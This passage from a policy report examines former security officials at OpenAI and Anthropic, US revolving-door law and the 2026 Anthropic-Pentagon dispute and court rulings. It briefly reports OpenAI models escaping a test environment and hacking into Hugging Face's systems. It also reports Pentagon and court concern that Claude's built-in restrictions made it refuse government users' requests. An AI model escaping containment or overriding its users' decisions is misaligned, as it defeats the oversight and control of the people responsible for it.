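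The study supports the idea that a military background can affect corporate decisions, but it is much weaker evidence about retired generals. Many of the chief executives served for a few years when they were young and then spent decades in business, while a four-star officer has spent a whole career in the military and may join a board within months of leaving. A chief executive also runs the company, whereas a director has one vote among several. If the result did apply to retired generals, it would suggest that they make more careful directors, which is not the effect that critics of military influence fear.

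### What US law forbids

American law restricts what former officers may say to the government far more than it restricts whom they may work for. Under the main criminal statute, a former official may never represent a company to the government on a particular matter, such as a contract, in which he participated personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under his responsibility during his last year of service. Senior officials also may not try to influence their old agency on anyone else's behalf during a one-year cooling-off period. Guidance from the U.S. Army treats the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency as separate agencies for this purpose. An Army general who retires after a two-year tour at the Defense Intelligence Agency therefore may not lobby that agency or the Army for a client during that year, but this rule does not stop him from approaching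 the Navy.

A separate procurement law bars some officials from taking pay from a contractor for a year, whether as an employee, a consultant or a director. It applies to those who held certain roles in a contract with that company worth more than $10 million, or made certain decisions about it. They may still take pay from a division of the company that makes something different. Some former officials must also get a written opinion from a Pentagon ethics lawyer before they accept a contractor's money in their first two years after leaving.

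In 2017 Senator John McCain won a broader rule, known as Section 1045, which bars one-star and two-star officers from lobbying on Pentagon business for one year after they leave, and three-star and four-star officers for two years. The ban covers lobbying anyone in the department, as well as lobbying officials elsewhere in the executive branch about defence. It also covers behind-the-scenes work, such as research and planning, done to support someone else's lobbying. The Department of Defense's *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020), formally Instruction 1000.32, sets out how the department should apply the ban.

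A retired officer who joins a company's board can advise on products, hiring, security or strategy from the first day, provided that procurement law does not bar the pay, the advice does not support lobbying and he does not use non-public information from his old job. General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, joined Lockheed Martin's board five months after he left the military. According to POGO's *The Pentagon's Revolving Door Keeps Spinning* (2022), Heidi Grant, a civilian who ran the agency that handles foreign arms sales, moved to a senior post at Boeing "quite literally overnight". In *Defense Lobbying Ban Might Drain the Pentagon Swamp*, POGO welcomed Section 1045's lobbying ban but noted its exceptions, which include speeches, requests for meetings and service on advisory committees.

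Enforcement of post-employment restrictions is limited. GAO found only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff in a decade, which could mean that most people comply or that nobody checks. The Pentagon's inspector general told GAO that the office does not track the number of alleged or confirmed violations.

Some defence experts think the law already goes too far. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works mainly for the Pentagon, called Section 1045 the most problematic of the ethics provisions it reviewed. Its researchers thought the ban on behind-the-scenes work had little to do with improper influence and was a clumsy way to stop the misuse of inside information. They also objected that the rule stops former officials from contacting organisations where they probably never knew anyone. If the harm comes from personal access, they are right that the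 law should focus on contact. But without the ban on behind-the-scenes work, a retired general barred from phoning his successor could still tell a colleague whom to call and what to say.

In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to remove the rule on background work. According to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*, the proposal would also narrow the two-year ban to cover only the official's former agency or office. The department said the limits could hurt recruitment and cut it off from the expertise of former staff, and that the rule on background work was difficult to enforce. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute called this reasoning a "cop-out". A similar request failed in 2020. By September 2026, according to POGO, the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill and the two chambers were about to negotiate a final text.

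### Companies with mostly civilian customers

A frontier laboratory earns most of its money from businesses and consumers, who do not care whether a director knows the head of Army purchasing. GAO's figures allow a rough check on how much such connections matter in commercial sales, because five of its 14 contractors sell the Pentagon mainly ordinary commercial goods and services. General Dynamics had about 65 former officials per billion dollars of Pentagon contracts in 2019, while McKesson, which distributes medicines, had fewer than 4. A company does not need a general to sell medicines at a list price, but one that builds submarines to order has only one American customer and must understand it very well.

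FedEx is an exception to this pattern, with 39 former officials per billion dollars, about twice Lockheed Martin's 19. FedEx is a very large employer, so some of these people may have had jobs unconnected with the Pentagon, but the figures do not show whether they did. The figures also cover mostly middle-ranking staff rather than directors.

An AI laboratory is somewhere between McKesson and General Dynamics. It sells much the same model to everyone, but the armed forces may want special versions, secure installations and different terms of use, all of which take negotiation. Access should therefore become more valuable to a laboratory as its defence business grows. If laboratories appoint former officials mainly for access, the appointments should follow the contracts, and a company that gave up defence work should lose interest in making them.

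The risk that officials will favour a future employer does not depend on how much of the company's revenue comes from defence. In 2017 a product manager in the Pentagon's digital service was working on a huge cloud computing contract while seeking a job at Amazon, whose customers are overwhelmingly civilian. The inspector general found that the manager had not disclosed the job negotiations and had made false statements about them. The Justice Department declined to prosecute. An official who tests or buys AI models could be in the same position, and a laboratory that pays far more than the government would be a tempting employer.

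Of the roles that retired officers play on defence company boards, vouching for the company probably carries over best to AI laboratories. Most customers and legislators cannot tell whether an AI model is safe, much as investors could not tell whether a Theranos machine worked, and a famous board member's reputation substitutes for that knowledge. Theranos shows that a distinguished commander can sit on a technology company's board without learning that its main product does not work, though it is a single case and, as a fraud, a poor guide to honest companies.

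There is still a good case for appointing retired officers. GAO accepts that the revolving door benefits both sides, since contractors gain skills that officials developed in government and the Pentagon finds the contractors easier to deal with. Hartung and Fisher reply that senior officials who enter the arms industry contribute little expertise because over 90% of them become lobbyists, a figure from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Their own data do not fit that reply very well, at least for the highest ranks. Only five of the four-star officers joined lobbying firms, while three times as many became directors or advisers at smaller contractors. Some of them surely used their government contacts as well, but the job title alone does not show that they offered nothing else.

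An AI laboratory has particular reasons to want retired officers' expertise. Some know how foreign states steal secrets, and senior officers have run very large organisations in which a mistake can kill people. Officers with this experience are not always eager to adopt new systems. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, told a House committee in 1959 that outsiders went over his head to press him into projects he thought not worthwhile. A director as sceptical as Rickover would be useful on a board under commercial pressure to release a model early.

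The company could hire a retired general to run the security department or advise the board for a fee, and so get the same expertise without giving the general a vote. The argument for a full seat is that a director can insist that managers fix a weakness, whereas managers can ignore an adviser. This argument is stronger for weaknesses in the company's computer security than for weaknesses in how its models behave.

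Some officers have limited their conflicts of interest themselves. Lieutenant General Thomas Bostick, who commanded the US Army Corps of Engineers, joined a biotechnology company and told POGO that he had committed never to do business with the Corps. A retired officer on an AI company's board could make a similar promise about his old agency. This would protect the agency from favouritism, but his career there would still influence how he saw the company's decisions.

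## Security officials in AI companies and the powers they hold

Of the former security officials who work for AI companies, a few vote on company decisions, some run teams, and many only give advice. Among those at OpenAI and Anthropic, Paul Nakasone has the most direct say over what a company releases, because he sits on OpenAI's board and joined the committee that can block the release of its models.

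### What OpenAI's safety committee can decide

In May 2024, OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee, which at first could only make recommendations. OpenAI put four directors in charge of it, including chief executive Sam Altman, and added five of the company's technical and policy experts (OpenAI, 2024). The company also planned to consult two former government cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Paul Nakasone joined the committee on 13 June, about four months after he retired from the NSA.

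In September the committee became formally independent of management. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns.

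The committee got firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a public mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change and obtained commitments in return for not opposing it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

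All of these powers let the committee delay or stop a release, but nothing in the published terms lets it order one. A member who fears that a rival country is catching up can vote against a delay or argue for speed on the full board, but he cannot use the committee to overrule managers who want to wait. A member who thinks a model would help foreign hackers could use the committee to hold it back. The committee's voting rules are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many members it takes to stop a model.

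When O'Brien (2025) interviewed Kolter for the Associated Press article *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed much of OpenAI's restructuring. He said the committee's requests for more data had held up other releases too, and he recalled no pushback from the company. The committee has therefore used its power, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, why, or how Nakasone voted.

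Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. All its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise they were its own. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, but has not said whether anyone had told its members about earlier failures to contain the models.

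### Who sits on the committee now

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

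Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian US body for testing AI models. Part of his work there has been to evaluate capabilities that matter for national security, but he is not a security official. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself in his government post from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. It announced no matching limit on what he may do at OpenAI.

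Kolter's appointment gives him a say over releases but no vote on the company's business, because he is only an observer on its board. Nakasone has both a say and a vote. He was on the committee in November 2025, when O'Brien described its membership, and Inside Philanthropy still listed him as a director of the foundation in August 2026. Not For Private Gain found that everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter was also on the company's board. Nakasone can therefore vote on commercial decisions, which may include defence work, as well as on safety. He has also kept a professional interest in defence outside OpenAI. When he joined OpenAI's board, Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) described him as founding director of its Institute of National Defense.

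Nakasone's expertise has become more relevant to release decisions than it was in 2024. By September 2026 OpenAI had rated its Astra model's cyber capabilities as critical, the highest level in its risk framework. Nakasone led both US Cyber Command and the NSA, so he is well placed to judge what a hostile government could do with such a model. Christiano's expertise is in whether models will escape their developers' control. The Hugging Face attack involved both problems, since the models used skilled hacking to get around limits their developers had set.

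### Former officials on OpenAI's staff

Most of the former officials at OpenAI are employees who have no vote on the board but are responsible for the company's day-to-day dealings with the government. Katrina Mulligan, who worked on special operations policy at the Pentagon, leads the company's national security partnerships. According to The Washington Times (2025), she told an audience in June 2025 that she was working on four projects, involving the national laboratories, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the industrial base.

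Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was previously acting under secretary of defense for policy and had worked at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. OpenAI has advertised for someone to report to her and lead its engagement with the government on cyber testing, in response to official plans for classified benchmarks. Whoever holds that job can influence how OpenAI responds to the government's testers, which may matter more than a famous adviser's opinion, although the job attracts much less attention.

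It is harder to establish exactly when these people arrived. Claw Times, a website summarising an investigation by the left-wing magazine Jacobin, dates Mulligan's appointment to February 2024 and Baker's to August. It counts more than a dozen recruits with national security backgrounds that year. Two of them, Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, came from the Commerce Department office that subsidises chip factories. Schwartz ran that office's national security division.

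On 2 November 2026, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, its most senior recent recruit from the Pentagon, as "senior counselor for national security modernization", a role it created for him. Driscoll, a former Army officer, had resigned two months earlier as Army secretary, a civilian post. He will advise OpenAI's leaders and outside partners, especially on work with US allies, and help its teams understand what security institutions need. Explaining those needs could also bring the security state's priorities into the company.

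*OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, who sees Driscoll's appointment as part of a "trend" of hiring significant officials to win government business. As Army Secretary, Driscoll pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, a policy that could help OpenAI, though this does not show that he had a job there in mind. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left government after months of tension with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He is therefore unlikely to be Hegseth's representative inside the company. The cooling-off rules restrict his contacts with his old department, but not the advice he gives to OpenAI's staff.

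### Anthropic's advisers

Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists 11 members. Roy Blunt and Jon Tester are former senators. David Cohen was deputy director of the CIA, Patrick Shanahan was acting defence secretary in the first Trump administration, and Dave Luber was director of cybersecurity at the NSA. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby each ran the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Christopher Fonzone was a top lawyer for the intelligence agencies, Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken advised congressional leaders on security, and Richard Fontaine heads the think tank CNAS.

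Both parties are well represented on the council, but it has no retired generals or admirals, so concern about retired officers entering politics has little bearing on it. Its members are mostly civilians who ran security agencies, wrote security law or controlled defence budgets, and they know how the government makes security decisions.

The council advises Anthropic on finding uses for AI that strengthen the United States and its close allies, in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. It also helps with government partnerships and industry standards for the responsible use of AI in national security. Its published remit does not include decisions about when to release a model. Anthropic could ignore everything the council recommends, and has published no record of the council's advice.

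Fontaine has more power than the others because, when the council began, he was also a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Trustees do not decide on particular models or contracts, but they can influence every later decision by choosing the people who make it, or in Feaver's terms, the agents. Fontaine is a foreign policy specialist who once advised Senator John McCain. He has not been a soldier or an intelligence chief, so calling him a "security official" stretches the term.

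Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, was Anthropic's head of national security when he spoke at the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025). James Baker joined the company in May 2026 as "strategist-in-residence". He ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that studies how long-term changes, including new technology, will affect military power, from 2015 to 2025.

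Baker's job at Anthropic is to lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. When he described his plans in Washington Technology's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic*, however, he talked mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves much faster than their makers expect. He said that people were not thinking enough about it, and that the greatest risk was to the survival of present institutions. Many alignment researchers also worry about self-improving systems. An official who has spent decades studying rival states can evidently take up other questions, although one interview is not enough to establish how he spends his time at work.

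The table sorts the main posts at the two companies by formal power. Christiano appears for comparison.

| Formal power | Person | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Board vote and a say over model release | Paul Nakasone | OpenAI director; joined its safety committee in June 2024 |
| Say over model release, no vote on the company's board | Paul Christiano | OpenAI safety committee, from September 2026 |
| Vote on who joins the board | Richard Fontaine | Anthropic trustee when its advisory council began in August 2025 |
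| Staff authority | Katrina Mulligan, Sasha Baker | OpenAI's national security partnerships and policy |
| Staff authority | Tarun Chhabra | Anthropic's head of national security by July 2025 |
| Advice or analysis | Dan Driscoll | OpenAI counsellor, from November 2026 |
| Advice or analysis | James Baker | Anthropic strategist, from May 2026 |
| Advice only | The ten other council members | Anthropic, from August 2025 |

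### How many officials have moved

The broadest count comes from the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which had counted 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry by 3 August. The project is a watchdog group that wants future Democratic administrations to keep such people out of senior posts. It searched for former officials at AI companies, judged their seniority from their titles and work, and checked their careers against biographies and government records. It defined the industry broadly, including chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies and investment firms as well as laboratories.

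Nine days later, the project put the total at over 100 in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). It counted 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir, the data analysis company that works for the armed forces. All nine at Meta came from the State Department or the White House. The article gave no totals for Google or for SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI, so its figures cannot show whether OpenAI and Anthropic recruit more security officials than those two rivals.

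The published text does not give the number of the 98 who came from security posts. It lists 13 people at the four companies, seven of whom had worked at the Pentagon or the National Security Council. The project chose these names to illustrate an argument about influence, so seven in 13 does not indicate the proportion among the rest. Many of the others may have worked on trade, consumer protection or energy.

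The tracker also leaves out people who served only under Trump, including Driscoll, and cannot show whether AI companies hire more former officials than other industries do. According to the project, the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay in government. Still, 22 former senior officials from one administration is a lot for a single company.

### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

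Influence also runs from the companies to the armed forces. On 13 June 2025 the U.S. Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, forming Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) lists two chief technology officers, Palantir's Shyam Sankar and Meta's Andrew Bosworth, along with OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, and its former research chief, Bob McGrew, who was by then advising Thinking Machines Lab.

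None of the four had a military background, and their training was to last two weeks. They kept their civilian jobs, and the Army did not require them to recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Pentagon. The timing looked bad because Meta had just announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to seek military contracts, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony. Palantir already had a $759 million Army contract for AI work.

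Army spokesman Steve Warren answered that the executives were "not making acquisition decisions" and were not senior decision-makers. He said the Army wanted competition, and that favouring one company would defeat the purpose. The Military.com report *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) draws on interviews with nearly two dozen Army and Pentagon officials, defence analysts and congressional aides. The interviewees strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but almost all criticised how the Army had done it. Katherine Kuzminski of CNAS argued that the country would need more such people in a war in the Indo-Pacific, including logistics experts from companies such as FedEx.

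Warren's answer deals with only part of the problem, because an adviser who never sees a contract can still influence what the Army decides it needs, and a supplier whose executive took part in that discussion may be better prepared to bid. A year later the U.S. Army (2026) credited the first group with influencing investment in the Army's own factories and depots, as well as early strategies for autonomous systems and drone defence. OpenAI had been working with Anduril on drone defence since late 2024. Nobody has shown that Weil advised on anything that benefited OpenAI, but a recusal rule would have made it easier to determine whether he did.

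The $200 million contract is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. A contract of that size normally takes far longer than a few days to arrange, so Weil's commission is very unlikely to have led to it. The Army's and OpenAI's growing interest in each other better explains both the commission and the contract.

Driscoll, then Army secretary, commissioned the second group on 10 June 2026. Its members were Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research laboratory and later a vice president at Reddit. According to the Army's descriptions, none of them was working for a frontier laboratory. By then the Army described Weil as a former OpenAI executive, while Bosworth was still at Meta.

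These reservists fit Feaver's model better than Nakasone does, because a reserve officer on duty has superiors who can give him orders. But his company pays most of his income, so he has two principals, who may want different things from the same advice.

### Protection from spies or a route to defence work

When Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, the company said he would help protect its supercomputers, customers' data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without OpenAI's permission or safeguards, so protecting them is a sensible reason to want a former NSA director. OpenAI also expected him to help it understand how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks against cyberattacks.

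Edward Snowden, who revealed the NSA's mass surveillance programmes in 2013, called Nakasone's appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" and argued that there could be only one reason for it (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision*). His only evidence was Nakasone's old job at the NSA, and guarding against theft is an obvious second reason. Snowden's suspicion is understandable given the agency's record, but it concerns what Nakasone might do rather than anything he has done.

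Responsible Statecraft argued more carefully that the appointment would help to normalise military uses of AI. Its reporter, Stavroula Pabst, pointed out that OpenAI had quietly removed a ban on military applications from its website earlier in 2024. This supports her view of the company's direction, but Nakasone did not start the change, because OpenAI dropped the ban months before he arrived. If Mulligan did join in February, the company was already recruiting for defence partnerships too. It seems to have decided to work with the security state and then looked for people who knew how to do it.

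The need to keep out spies may explain Nakasone's seat, but not most of the other posts. Mulligan builds partnerships with security agencies, Driscoll promotes the use of AI by allies, and Anthropic's council looks for government applications, as the companies openly say. The critics are right that these posts exist to expand security work, but they still have to show that such work is harmful.

The few public statements by these officials show no common position. In April 2026 Sasha Baker told a conference that analysts, soldiers and diplomats would need training to go on applying "appropriate human judgment" when they use AI, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses 'appropriate human judgment' in AI* (2026). She was arguing for caution in using AI, with a phrase she took from the Pentagon, where she used to work.

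Anthropic's experience is some evidence that hiring security officials does not make a company obey the government. Its executives refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for guiding fully autonomous weapons, even though the company had appointed a former acting defence secretary to its advisory council. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The council may have advised Anthropic to refuse, advised it to give way, or had no part in the decision.

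Even less is publicly known about how Nakasone has used his position. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI has never publicly defined which decisions count as "safety and security", so the contract may have fallen outside the committee's authority. If the committee did review it and Nakasone did not recuse himself, then he, a former NSA director, helped judge whether his old department could safely use the company's models.

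## Military contracts and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2024 OpenAI dropped the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or hurt people, and said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Whether a general-purpose model is a military product depends in large part on its list of permitted uses. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed two items on such a list.

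### How Claude reached the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the lawsuit that followed the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had won a contract with the same maximum in June, and Google and xAI received theirs in July.

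Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow human intentions, running software that watches for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and making customers accept a usage policy. Security agencies got Claude Gov, a version with weaker controls. Its monitoring software records a risk score for each request but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy was also looser, and by January 2026 it let the Pentagon's users analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

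The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI kills without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce either limit by technical means or see directly how the Pentagon was using the model. Both limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to keep.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two restrictions. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the civilian under secretary for research and engineering.

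Amodei gave different reasons for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that a mistake could be grave. This is an engineering judgement that a better model could change. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not foresee, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The point about the law is political and would still apply if Claude worked perfectly.

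On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it he instructed the department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. This left Michael little room to grant one supplier an exception. Amodei argued his case publicly in a long January essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and in a February interview with The New York Times.

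Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with excluding it as a security risk.

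Amodei wrote in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access Hegseth wanted. He also wrote that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had already offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The orders of 27 February and the designation

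At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

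Civilian agencies obeyed at once. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, the Treasury stopped using Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it.

Michael set out the formal reasoning afterwards, in a four-page memorandum on the risks that he wrote on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had used the negotiations for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

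### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused, which lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the agreement still ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

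OpenAI said its contract with the Pentagon refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when the parties signed, so the Pentagon could not weaken the agreement by loosening its own policy. It also said that the models would run only in the cloud, alongside safety software that OpenAI controls, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. After critics found the surveillance terms too weak, the company added an explicit bar on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

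In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called this arrangement "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, but he had a point about who decides disputed cases. Anthropic's two limits applied regardless of what the law permitted, whereas OpenAI says its contractual limits rely heavily on existing law, which the Pentagon's lawyers will usually be the first to interpret. If they approve a use that OpenAI thinks violates those limits, the company must rely on its software, its staff or its right to end the contract.

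The technical safeguards OpenAI described are also hard to reconcile with the case against Anthropic. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. A supplier that runs its own safety software alongside the model has more practical power to interrupt an operation. If OpenAI described its deal accurately, the Pentagon accepted a form of control from OpenAI that it called intolerable in Anthropic's case, even though Anthropic never had that control.

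### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, each with its own route through the courts. The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, allows a defence secretary to keep a supplier out of sensitive military information systems. It defines the risk as that of an "adversary" sabotaging or otherwise subverting such a system. The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines the risk more broadly, to cover acts by "any person". Anthropic (2026) stressed in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that these were separate designations made under different powers.

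Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the routes differ because Congress gave companies excluded under the 2018 Act 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The challenges to the older designation and to the orders of 27 February went to an ordinary trial judge.

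| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Measures at issue | Designation under § 3252, Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors | Designation under the 2018 Act |
| First ruling | 26 March: measures blocked | 8 April: request to suspend the designation refused |
| Main ruling | 27 August: measures unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
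| Further steps | Government's appeal against the March ruling, on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled | Petition for rehearing, 13 October |

#### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided the free speech claim using a standard test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures regardless of the speech.

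The government argued that a silent refusal by Anthropic would have led to the same result. Lin did not believe this. The two limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and raised Anthropic's clearance, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government had also kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company discussed Mythos, a new model with strong cyber capabilities, with the White House, and according to news reports, the NSA had begun to deploy it.

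She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing before punishing it, and that Hegseth had misused § 3252. She reasoned that Congress aimed that law at covert sabotage, not at a company that openly insists on a contract term. The department also broke its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Under questioning, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude mid-operation and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

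Lin did not rule for Anthropic on every point. She rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also repeated that the Pentagon may buy AI from any supplier it chooses. But the government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commerce between contractors and Anthropic.

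#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April, when it refused to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that order and the later steps in the case.

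In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026, No. 26-1049), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under the 2018 Act. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority relied on Claude's behavior as well as the contract. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas.

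Katsas accepted Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

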